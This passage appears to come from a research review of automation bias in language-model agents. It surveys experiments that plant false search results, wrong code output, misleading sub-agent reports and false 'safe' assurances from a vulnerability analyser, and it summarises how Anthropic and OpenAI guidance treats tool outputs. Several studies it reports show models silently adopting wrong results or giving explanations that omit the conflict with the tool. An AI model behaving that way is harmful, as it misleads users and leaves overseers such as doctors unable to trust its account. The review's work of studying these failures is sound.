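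A model with a positive asymmetry accepts assurances more readily than warnings. In security work, this is more dangerous than the reverse. Missing a vulnerability usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm, so accepting warnings more readily would be justified.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish guidance on how their models should behave, and some of it covers tool results. This guidance addresses whether a model should obey instructions it finds in a tool's output and, separately, whether it should believe the output, which is the question relevant to automation bias.

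Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs", and gives the outputs of Claude's own sub-agents the same status. Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. For example, if a user shares an email, Claude should take into account that the email contains instructions but not simply follow them.

Anthropic writes that Claude "might reasonably trust the outputs of a well-established programming tool" unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, and that it should be sceptical of low-quality websites. In the terms used above, this sets a high starting value of *q* for some sources and a low one for others. The exception for faulty tools is narrower than the rule requires. A classifier that is right 95% of the time is working as designed when it gets one patient in 20 wrong, and the only reason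 to reject its score may be in the patient's chart. Anthropic's general request that Claude use good judgment about such inputs would have to cover that case. *Claude's Constitution* lists advice on weighing search results of differing reliability among the more specific guidelines that Anthropic might issue.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, with more emphasis on good judgment where instructions give no answer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, notes a new section on how models should handle memories, past conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar"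 overall. The earlier wording on tools is therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, though individual passages may have changed.

That earlier wording, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), is mostly about whether a model should obey tool outputs. They "have no authority by default", so a model should treat instructions inside them as information. But a user can delegate authority to them, even implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe this as a clarification for cases where following the output fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

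OpenAI also tells the model to consider where such instructions came from. An instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. In one example, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, and the page recommends disabling two-factor authentication. The model should notice that this contradicts normal security practice and ask before acting. The ward example requires the same kind of reasoning, because in both cases the content itself gives a reason to doubt a usually reliable source.

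But rules about authority don't apply to a bare risk score, so a model could follow all of them and still record the woman as low risk. The most relevant advice in the 2025 text is for developers. OpenAI asks them to give the model enough information about each tool to judge how trustworthy it is. That would help when *q* is unknown, provided that the developer knows the tool's accuracy and the model takes it into account.

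Both companies present these documents as goals. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

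## How often do models adopt wrong results from search, code and other models?

Models often adopt wrong tool results, even on questions they can answer correctly on their own. In tests published in September 2026, Yang and colleagues found that 14 models adopted a plausible wrong answer from web search 68.0% of the time, a false claim from a sub-agent 40.1% of the time and a wrong number from a code executor 35.5% of the time. How much of this is over-reliance depends on how easy the errors were to see and what other evidence the models had.

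### Planting errors in three tools

The search test uses 418 factual questions. The agent writes its own queries, and a real search engine returns up to five results for each. Before the agent sees these results, a second language model rewrites the relevant passages to support a wrong answer that the researchers chose in advance, and removes the correct answer wherever it appears. This happens on every search, so the agent can't find the right answer by searching again.

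Each question has three possible wrong answers: a plausible one, the correct answer to a different question in the set, and an invented one. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, these are Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor; "11"; and Teslan Fengrave, who doesn't exist. When a question asks for a number or a date, the invented answer is extreme, such as the year 54543 instead of 1971.

One document in the sub-agent test is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The Transformer relies on a mechanism called attention, but the false summary describes it as using convolution, an older technique. In a milder version, the sub-agent's summary is accurate except for one added false claim, for example that the paper shows the Transformer can summarise documents effectively.

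The code test has 300 arithmetic problems. The agent writes a short program for each one, and the researchers multiply or divide every number the program prints by a factor fixed for that problem. In half of the problems they also reverse the sign. One problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, the power to which 2.5 must be raised to give 637.1, which is 7.047. If the researchers multiplied by 1.2, the program would print 8.456, and running it again would give the same number. The agent could still catch the error, because 2.5 to the power of 8 is about 1,526, well above 637.1.

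### How many errors reached the answer

| Tool and planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: invented name or extreme number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search: answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: false claim replaces a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code: off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
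| Code: off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

On questions they could answer correctly on their own, the 14 models adopted plausible but wrong search results more than half the time, on average, and wrong program output a third of the time.

The sub-agent figures are harder to interpret because a model may leave a false claim out of its summary for lack of space, not because it rejected the claim. When six of the models received accurate reports, their summaries included the true headline claim only 68.1% of the time. The adoption rate of about 40% may therefore understate how readily models accept a sub-agent's claims.

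The sub-agent override rate, by contrast, overstates how often a false report leads a model to abandon something it knows. A third of the documents are papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, so a model that described one correctly without the tool must have inferred the claim from the title. The override rate was 49.4% on those papers and 18.8% on older ones, and the lower figure is the better estimate.

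The override rate for plausible search errors ranged from 21.3% for Google's Gemini-3.7-flash to 76.4% for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano. For code errors, it ranged from 4.7% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano. A model that resisted one tool's errors didn't necessarily resist another's. Muse-Glimmer-30B, for example, abandoned 59.1% of its correct answers when search results were wrong. The four OpenAI models solved between 85% and 94% of the arithmetic problems without the code executor, but abandoned about half or more of those correct answers when the executor was wrong.

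Larger models usually had lower override rates, though GPT-OSS-120B, for example, had a slightly higher rate for code than GPT-OSS-20B. Two Qwen models had lower override rates for search and code when they reasoned at length before answering, but not for the sub-agent.

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four models that they call frontier models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer in 48.9% to 59.3% of cases, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. These results are better than the average of the original 14 models, but some of the 14 did as well or better. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. In this test, Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing an answer if it answered correctly once without the tool, so lucky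 guesses affected the results more than in the main test.

### Harder tasks

The main tests ask for one fact, one sum or a few short summaries. On questions that require two to four facts in sequence, three models had an average override rate of 47.3% for search. On word problems with awkwardly large numbers, seven models had an average override rate of 21.4% for code, ranging from 0.3% to 35.7%.

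The most dramatic override rate, 91.9%, comes from multiple-choice questions about long documents. The agent never saw the document, only a sub-agent's report in which one decisive sentence was false. Without a report, the models averaged only 40.3% on these four-option questions, and with a correct report they scored 99.2%, so following the report was sensible. Some of the answers that the models "knew" were probably luck, since random guessing would get at least two out of three tries right on about 16% of such questions. The result mainly shows how much depends on a sub-agent when the agent can't see the source.

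In another test, an agent had to find a literary fact, look up the matching value in a table and do a calculation with it. Six models did 54 of these tasks, using a code executor and either search or a sub-agent. When both tools were correct, accuracy was 98.4% with search and 98.8% with the sub-agent. When both were wrong, it fell to 19.8% and 26.2%.

When a task contains both a wrong fact and a wrong calculation, accepting either one makes the answer wrong. With search, the models adopted 62.6% of the wrong facts and 52.7% of the wrong calculations. If these errors were independent, a model would reject both about 18% of the time, which is close to the accuracy that Yang and colleagues observed.

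### When a tool is worse than no tool

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate question, whether an agent would be better off without the tool. The experiment kept the agent's prompt, available actions and number of steps the same and changed only whether the tool returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or none.

The main task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia page. The F1 score, given here from 0 to 100, measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. In the misleading condition, the tool returned paragraphs from other pages instead of the ones the agent had asked for.

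| Model | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Faithful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 2.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 0.3 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 0.1 | 39.1 |

All four models did worse with misleading evidence than with none. The models date from 2024 and three are small, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

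Low scores don't prove deference either, because an agent that copies a wrong answer and one that never answers both score close to zero. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind, but two details suggest that many were non-answers. The misleading paragraphs were off-topic, so they often contained no specific wrong answer to copy. GPT-4o also used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps in this condition, which suggests that it kept searching until it ran out of steps.

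The same doubt applies to FEVER, a task in which the agent checks claims against Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.2% with faithful evidence, 67.1% with none and 11.0% with misleading evidence. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%. An agent given irrelevant paragraphs could reasonably answer "not enough info", one of the labels in the original FEVER dataset, even though that answer is wrong for a claim that Wikipedia settles.

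A small calculator test comes closer to testing deference, because a model can copy the wrong number a calculator returns. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of 100 school-level word problems with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing and 14% when its results were off by about 10%. Some failures may still have been missing answers rather than wrong ones.

The three-way comparison can still help in deciding whether to connect a tool. If a search tool returns faithful evidence in some runs and misleading evidence in the rest, the HotpotQA scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B would do better without it only if the evidence were misleading in more than 56% of runs. The threshold is about 21% for GPT-4o, which could answer more questions without the tool. Models that know more gain less from faithful evidence and can lose more when the evidence is misleading.

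### When correct evidence is within reach

Tools are rarely wrong every time, and Zhang and colleagues also tested a case in which only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 with no evidence and 44.8 with faithful evidence. It scored 9.5 when every search returned pages on related topics that lacked the needed facts. In these tests, persistent errors lowered scores much more than a misleading first search did. Yang and colleagues' search test resembles the persistent case, since every query led to the same wrong answer, so its adoption rates may be higher than an agent would show on the open web.

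Agents can miss a tool's error even when it is easy to check. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave data-analysis agents questions about small tables, typically with five or six rows of numbers. A program altered the tool's output but not the tables. In one example, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. No error message appears, but the agent could catch the mistake by looking at the table.

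Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks (the software that runs an agent's steps), success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points from starting levels of 92–99%. Tao and Yin also counted how often an agent adopted the wrong conclusion without checking it or mentioning a problem. This rate differed greatly between models and, for GPT-5.4-mini, between frameworks. On 34 numerical tasks in one framework, GPT-5.4-mini did this in 79% of the runs where it received an altered result, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26%. In the other two frameworks used with both models, the rates were 52% and 55% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 17% and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

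Some models do much better with a calculator that fails occasionally. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave models school-level word problems and a calculator that was wrong on about 15% of calls. The errors were small, such as a result off by one or with two digits swapped, and the prompt included no warning about them. In a trial with 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 answered all of them correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 28. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, and Opus 4.8 used 6 without calling the tool again or mentioning the discrepancy.

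These scores are high partly because there were few errors. GPT-OSS-120B also got 28 right, but the researchers could trace the effect of only eight faults in its runs. The arithmetic was also easy. A model that has memorized 2 × 3 has a strong reason to reject 5, but to check a logarithm to three decimal places it would have to calculate it. In a larger test, eight models silently corrected, as Opus 4.8 did, between 10% and 85% of the faults whose effect Adeniji and colleagues could determine.

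How often the models checked results also depended on the task. Several models sometimes re-ran the calculator on the word problems, but none of the five tested on chemistry questions did so there. Those questions used molecular energies that the models had to look up and could not work out themselves. The models could still have checked the arithmetic, so having to trust one tool for the data may have made them less careful with the calculator.

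### Errors that tools make on their own

The experiments above all use planted errors, which may differ from the errors that tools really make. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, studied ordinary tool use by Qwen3-VL-30B, which answered questions about images using tools that read text, find objects and estimate depth. They asked the model for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's output changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. The other calls did not change whether the answer was right.

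To see whether faulty outputs caused the harm, Liu and colleagues had another model judge a sample of the outputs against the images. In 309 cases, the tool was wrong and the agent's answer before using it was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). Liu and colleagues call this a rough estimate because two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the sample about whether an output was checkable or correct.

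The 13.9% rate after faulty outputs also lacks a comparison with the rate after correct outputs. At least 11.8% of all calls began with a wrong answer, so at most 88.2% began with a right one. The 9.9% of calls that went from right to wrong therefore make up at least 11.2% of those that began right. The rate after faulty outputs may be little higher than the rate after outputs in general. The agent may sometimes lose a correct answer simply because another step gives it a chance to change its answer.

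A controlled test in the same work gives clearer evidence. Liu and colleagues showed the model photographs of objects and replaced the object detector's output with a message. When the message reported that the detector had found the object, the model gave an average probability of 99% that the object was visible. When the message reported that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 14%, although the object was in the picture. The false message therefore outweighed visual evidence that the model could interpret correctly.

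### Is it reasonable to trust tools that are usually right?

Search engines and code executors are usually right, so a model that follows them may be doing what it should. With working tools, six of the models Yang and colleagues tested answered 94.2% of the search questions and 99.8% of the arithmetic problems correctly, compared with averages of about 53% and 86% without tools. If a model should defer to whichever source is more likely to be right, these six should follow both tools unless something about the case suggests an error. In the tests with faulty tools, the researchers made every result wrong, but the models had no way of knowing that in advance.

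This defence applies fairly well to plausible search errors, because all the relevant results agreed on the wrong answer and nothing else in the context contradicted it. For facts that change, such as who holds an office, a recent search result should usually outweigh a model's memory.

That reasoning doesn't apply to facts that can't change. A model that weighed its memory against search results sensibly would rely more on memory for these facts, but the override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change, close to the 56.1% for facts that change quickly. Albert II, the wrong answer that displaced Laika, was a monkey that flew on an American rocket in 1949 without reaching orbit. A model that answers "Laika" from memory has good reason to doubt such a result, though many people would also hesitate if several sources agreed on it.

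It is also hard to fault a model for accepting small arithmetic errors. Ignoring sign, half of the errors in the milder condition were smaller than about 10%, and the prompt told the models to use the tool to solve the problem. When the sign was correct, the override rate was 50.9%. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) describe college students' calculator use as similarly uncritical. For *When calculators lie*, they programmed an on-screen calculator to give students wrong answers to some problems, in one study by adding 15%, and recorded whether the students reported suspicion, overrode the answer or checked it again.

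Models caught most reversed signs, which are much easier to notice, and the override rate fell to 15.5%. *Tools Fail* (2024) had already found that models tended to copy a broken calculator's output, but that reversed signs did not sharply reduce the accuracy of GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5. The newer models that Yang and colleagues tested still varied. Gemini-3.7-flash and Gemma-4-31B never gave up a correct answer for one with a reversed sign, but GPT-OSS-120B did so 41.2% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 44.4%, rates that the usual reliability of code executors doesn't justify.

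Most models again showed some judgment when search results were absurd. Adoption fell from 68.0% for plausible answers to 12.6% for answers borrowed from other questions, such as "11" for the question about the chancellor. But not every borrowed answer was this absurd. A question about one person might have received another person's name, which could look reasonable, and Yang and colleagues don't report such cases separately.

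The 36.9% adoption rate for invented answers combines impossible answers, such as the year 54543 for a past event, with answers a model can't rule out, such as someone called Teslan Fengrave becoming chancellor after its training ended. The rate therefore can't show how often models accepted the impossible ones.

The larger arithmetic errors are a better test of how models treat absurd values. They were typically off by a factor of about 11, which would turn the base-2.5 logarithm of 637.1 from 7.047 into roughly 78, even though 2.5 to the power of 8 already exceeds 637.1. Gemini-3.7-flash gave up none of its correct answers to errors of this size, compared with 7.1% for the smaller ones. The rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.8% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 59.2% to 52.7% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some models wrote the correct value in their reasoning before reporting the executor's wrong one.

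## Do models defer to classifiers and program analysers?

Models do defer to classifiers and program analysers. Unlike search engines and code executors, which supply facts and numbers for a model to use in its answer, these tools can answer the model's question directly, so the model could adopt their verdict without working on the question itself. In the main experiment with a classifier, deferring was usually the right choice. An experiment with a program analyser gives better evidence of over-reliance, because the models accepted false reassurances that they could have checked against the code they were given.

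### A classifier that sorts research papers

Wang and Vemuri had an agent sort research papers into 40 subject categories. The agent could read the start of each paper's title and abstract and consult a classifier trained on a network of about 169,000 papers linked by citations. The classifier was a graph neural network, which predicts a paper's category from its citation links as well as its content.

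The tool offered three calls. One returned the predicted category with a confidence figure. Another returned an anomaly score, which, according to the agent's instructions, was higher when the classifier was more likely to be wrong. The third estimated the probability of a link between the paper and a neighbour (a paper that it cites or that cites it). The agent had enough budget to make all three calls.

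The agent running Qwen2.5-7B chose the classifier's category for 97.6% to 99.2% of papers, depending on the type of paper. Its choice matched the category it had given without any tool for only 17% to 37% of papers. In 83% of cases, it made a single call, read the predicted category and did not check the anomaly score.

To measure how much this deference hurt performance, Wang and Vemuri ran two other agents on the same papers. One had only the text, while the other had no classifier but could look up the known categories of up to ten neighbouring papers. The table groups the papers by how many of their neighbours share their category. None of the agents had this information.

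| Neighbours in the same category | Classifier alone | Agent with classifier | Agent with neighbours' categories | Agent with text only | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

The perfect selector gets a paper right if any of the three agents did. It beats the agent with the classifier by 12, 18 and 22 percentage points. Wang and Vemuri treat this gap as the loss from deferring, but that overstates the loss because the selector is given the right answer in advance. They estimate that using the usual signs of uncertainty could close at most about a third of the gap.

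### Was the deference blind?

Wang and Vemuri write in their title that agents "defer blindly" to such tools and that stronger models defer more. "Blindly" implies that the agent ignored reasons to doubt the classifier, but much of the evidence has a simpler explanation.

The prompt told the agent to call tools for evidence before answering, so consulting the classifier shows only that the agent followed instructions. Wang and Vemuri acknowledge this and base their claim on what the agent did with the result. But in all three groups of papers, the classifier was right about twice as often as the agent was from the text alone. An agent that has only its own reading and the classifier's output, and no particular reason to doubt the classifier on a given paper, should follow the classifier every time. The agent's departure from its own no-tool answers is also less concerning because between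 58% and 84% of those answers were wrong.

Not all small models defer almost completely to the classifier, but those that deferred less did worse on this task. Wang and Vemuri gave two other small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the same classifier and an English prompt instead of the original Chinese one. Mistral agreed with the classifier on 53% of papers and OLMo on 60%, while Qwen still agreed on 97.8% with the same English prompt. Mistral categorised 32% of the papers correctly and OLMo 36%, compared with 49% for the classifier alone.

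The agent agreed with the classifier about as often when the classifier was right on 30% of the papers in a group as when it was right on 71%. The agent may have been insensitive to the classifier's accuracy, but it couldn't tell which group a paper belonged to, and the classifier was more accurate than the agent's own reading in every group. A better test would substitute a classifier that is less accurate than the agent and check whether agreement falls.

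The agent's failure to read the anomaly score is harder to justify. The agent had information that the score was meant to warn of errors, and it could have obtained the score with one more call. A careful user would at least have checked it when the abstract pointed to a different category. However, Wang and Vemuri don't show that high scores were associated with errors, so checking might not have improved the agent's results.

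Wang and Vemuri also argue that the agent with the classifier had a better alternative and did not use it. When most of a paper's neighbours shared its category, looking up their categories gave 81% accuracy, against 71% for the classifier. But only the other agent had a tool for that lookup, so the result is better evidence about which tool a developer should connect than about the first agent's judgment.

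The same pattern appeared in a second network of Wikipedia articles on computer science, where Qwen agreed with the classifier on 96% to 100% of articles. In this network, the neighbour lookup beat the classifier on articles with *few* similar neighbours, 38% to 25%. An agent that had learned from the first network when to prefer the lookup would have chosen badly on the second.

### True and false notes about the same code

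An agent can check a claim about code by reading the code, whereas it can't easily check a predicted category. Liu and Gao used this to test whether models treat true and false claims differently. They took 916 pairs of functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of security flaws in C and C++ programs. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its developers' repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits, each ending in a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

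Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser, which lists a function's risky operations, such as reading from an array. For each one, it gives the conditions that always hold when the program reaches that point, and any concern that the function leaves unresolved.

One vulnerable function, from the multimedia program GPAC, uses a number called pps_id to pick an entry from an array. The function doesn't reject negative numbers, which would make the program access memory outside the array. GPAC's developers fixed it by changing line 11 to reject any number below 0 or above 255.

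A true note on the vulnerable version warns that pps_id could be negative. The false assurance replaces this warning with the claim that "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)". Line 12 contains only "return -1;", which checks nothing. A model could refute the note by reading that line and confirming that no other line checks this. If it accepts the note, it has no reason to examine the array access and may call the function safe.

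In the false alarms, by contrast, the repaired function gets the warning that applied before the repair, and the notes leave out the check that now makes the operation safe.

The analyser's true notes raised accuracy only slightly. In the two DeepSeek configurations that Liu and Gao tested this way, accuracy rose by two percentage points each when the models were given all of these notes, and by six and four points when they were given only the notes on the repaired operations. All of these gains could be due to chance. Because the gains were so small, even a modest loss of accuracy from false notes could make the analyser not worth connecting.

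### Models check alarms more than assurances

The first four configurations gave mixed results. The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected: true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
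| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances lowered detection for deepseek-chat. It missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught when given true notes, and caught only one that it had missed with true notes. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was similar but was measured on only 29 functions. Among seven other models, detection fell most for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, by 19 points each, and fell by 13 and 14 points for two others.

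False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and two of the first four were significantly more accurate with them. Liu and Gao found that a model typically looked at the operation named in the alarm, found the supposedly missing check, and judged the function safe.

Some of the harm from false assurances may come from losing a true warning, not from believing a false claim. For deepseek-chat, true notes raised detection by about six points compared with no notes. Replacing them with false assurances lowered it by 11, leaving it only about five points below its level without notes. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons cover slightly different functions. Liu and Gao didn't run the seven newer models without notes, so the 19-point drops can't be divided in the same way.

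The models' written answers are further evidence that they examined alarms more closely. Liu and Gao searched the answers for statements that a note was wrong:

- deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances.
- kimi-k3 disputed 61% and 24%.
- deepseek-v4-pro disputed 26% and 7%.
- qwen-plus was an exception, with 36% of false alarms and 45% of false assurances. When it disputed an assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases.

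The search missed at least a quarter of the disputes, so the true rates are higher. In a sample of answers labelled by two language models, the DeepSeek configurations rejected an estimated 70% to 81% of false alarms and 43% to 50% of false assurances.

The prompt's wording doesn't explain why the models trusted the analyser's assurances more than its alarms. The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which may have increased trust in the notes overall and, taken literally, gave the models no reason to check them. But that description also covered the alarms, and the models disputed most of those. Inability doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since deepseek-chat could refute most false assurances when asked to check them.

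### How large is the asymmetry?

Liu and Gao's asymmetry, the assurance shift minus the alarm shift, is a clearer measure of the effect than accuracy, which can hide it in models that label most functions vulnerable.

For the seven new models, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 0.11 on average, or 11 percentage points, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). It was positive for every model except kimi-k2.6, which called 79% of functions vulnerable even with true notes and hardly responded to false notes of either kind.

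A positive asymmetry can arise without models believing assurances. It averaged +0.13 in the first four configurations, but false assurances contributed only 0.03, and the rest came from false alarms that backfired. In the newer models, assurances account for about two-thirds of the effect, so the replication is better evidence of over-reliance.

The effect also varies between samples of code. On 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell by six points, which could be due to chance. Qwen-plus had seemed unaffected in the first test, but its detection rate on the new pairs fell from 89% to 78%. When Liu and Gao pooled all their samples, the rate fell by eight points for each model. They hadn't planned this analysis, but it is probably a better guide to the typical loss for these two models than either sample alone.

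People can respond quite differently from models. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students often obeyed false alarms. They had to open a separate drug reference to check an alarm, whereas the models already had the code in their context, so the effort of checking might explain some of the difference.

Models also respond differently when a tool gives a verdict without a reason. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, told eight models that an earlier analysis had marked a function "safe" or "vulnerable". They measured how far each model's detection and false-positive rates moved between the two labels, and the average effect was 23.5%. The label mostly changed how readily a model called code vulnerable, and had little effect on how well it distinguished safe code from vulnerable code. Models often switched to "vulnerable" without finding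 the flaw. A bare verdict doesn't point to a particular line, so a model has to audit the whole function again to check it. Liu and Gao's false alarms, by contrast, backfired partly because they showed the model where to look.

### Missing what the tool does not flag

If a tool wrongly reports that there is no flaw and the model then misses the flaw, the model has made a commission error, because it acted on a wrong statement. A test for omission errors needs a tool that gives no output about a problem, as the aid in Skitka's student experiment did for six events.

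One of Liu and Gao's conditions comes close to this design, with notes that were all true but raised concerns only about operations unrelated to the flaw. If models took the lack of a warning to mean the code was safe, they should have missed more flaws than with no notes. Accuracy didn't change for deepseek-chat and rose by one point for deepseek-flash, which is mild evidence against omission errors. But the figures combine vulnerable and repaired functions. A model that called more functions safe would do worse on the vulnerable ones and better on the repaired ones, and the average could hide both changes.

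A preliminary test by Liu and Gao found something closer to an omission effect. Deepseek-chat judged both versions of a function correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without notes, and in 11 with the analyser's notes. When the same notes were presented as a checklist to work through, it got only five or six pairs right, because it called more functions safe once it had dealt with every item. The analyser's list seems to have replaced the model's own search for flaws. The test was small, though, and the instruction to work through the list may have mattered more than the list itself.

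A tool can also report explicitly that it found nothing. In the *ToolGate* experiment, an object detector's report of this kind led a model to deny the presence of an object plainly visible in the photograph. Such a message falls between silence and a false assurance, because "nothing found" literally describes only the detector's search, but the model took it to mean that the object was absent.

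The same confusion can arise when a checking tool works properly but checks less than the model assumes. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models know when not to complete a task. In one case, an agent had to reconcile a person's heart-rate peaks with location and symptom records. Two locations recorded ten minutes apart were about 7 km from each other, too far to travel on foot in that time. The agent's verification tool checked only whether the timestamps lined up. Gemini 3 Flash ran the tool and, when the records passed, presented them as verified.

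None of the ten models listed for this case questioned the jump. Some relied on the verification tool, and others explained the jump away, for instance by suggesting that the person was "likely in transit". That is possible, since 7 km in ten minutes is 42 km/h, an ordinary speed for a car. The researchers report no version without the verification tool, so the models might have missed the jump anyway. They also picked the case because it illustrated a failure, so it shows what an omission error could look like but not how often tools cause such errors.

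In some of the same benchmark's tasks, the reason to stop, such as a failed call, contradictory records or an unexpected risk, appeared only in a tool's output. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that output and proceeded anyway. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" that researchers have found in people. The 74% figure isn't a rate of automation bias, though, because in many of these cases the tool's output correctly showed the problem and the agent failed to act on it.

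### Medical, moderation and risk-score tools

Few studies have tested whether language models defer to the classifiers that hospitals and online platforms use. The closest is a small pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). Four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then answered them again with access to an image-analysis tool that reported the opposite of the truth. The table covers only questions that a model had first answered correctly.

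| Model | Correct answers abandoned | Rate when the agent actually called the tool | Rate when the tool denied a real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 7.7% | 16.7% |

The rates differ widely between models, although each is based on only a few cases. Sonnet 5 looks more resistant than it was, because in seven of its 15 cases it never called the tool and never saw the false finding. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, so its resistance may come more from generally disregarding the tool than from spotting errors.

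The last column is the nearest medical equivalent of a false assurance. Three of the four models gave up correct answers somewhat more often when the tool reported a real finding as absent, but the samples are far too small to confirm the asymmetry that Liu and Gao found.

None of the models' explanations for the 25 abandoned answers mentioned a conflict with the tool's finding, so they would not have alerted a doctor. This count relies on labels from Claude Sonnet 5, which was itself one of the four models tested. Haiku 4.5 left the tool out of its explanation in 40% of its errors. The pilots who "remembered" fire indications that had never appeared also gave unreliable accounts of their own checks.

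Roy and colleagues made up their tool's findings by reversing the correct answers. Other researchers have connected agents to real medical models, though mostly to improve accuracy rather than measure deference. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) gave agents two models that answer questions about chest X-rays. When the two models disagreed and one was right, agents without special training picked the right one 54.0% and 57.5% of the time in two set-ups, little better than chance. In one example, the agent chose a wrong answer with a detailed justification over a right answer with none.

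*Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses six chest X-ray classifiers that tend to fail on different images. An agent that always followed the best single classifier would have averaged 74.7% accuracy across six datasets, while an agent trained to combine all six averaged 82.2%. For this kind of tool, training can therefore close at least some of the gap between the best single classifier and a perfect selector.

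*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, introduced faults into the tools that agents use to read and update patient records. Nine model configurations failed 32.2% to 67.8% of these tests, on tasks that each configuration could complete when the tools worked. A failure could be a wrong answer, a missing update or a forbidden change to a record, so these rates don't show how often an agent believed a false result.

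No published experiment appears to test the ward example directly, by giving a model a numerical risk score that conflicts with a patient's chart. The results from code suggest that a false "low risk" would do more harm than a false "high risk", but the two cases are only loosely comparable. A model can look up the line cited in an analyser's note, whereas a score of 0.08 doesn't refer to anything specific in the chart, so the model can only weigh it against everything else it has read.

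Content moderation has the same gap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model judge whether a user's comment is toxic, given an existing prediction of "safe" or "unsafe". The prompt includes a warning that this prediction may be wrong and an instruction to read the whole comment first. A developer could test whether such a warning works by running the same comments with the correct prediction, the wrong prediction and no prediction, then counting how many correct judgments the wrong prediction overturns.

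## Do models favour machine sources, and do they ever trust tools too little?

In some experiments, language models gave an algorithm or another AI more weight than a person, and in others they gave it less. They also sometimes reject a tool's correct answer.

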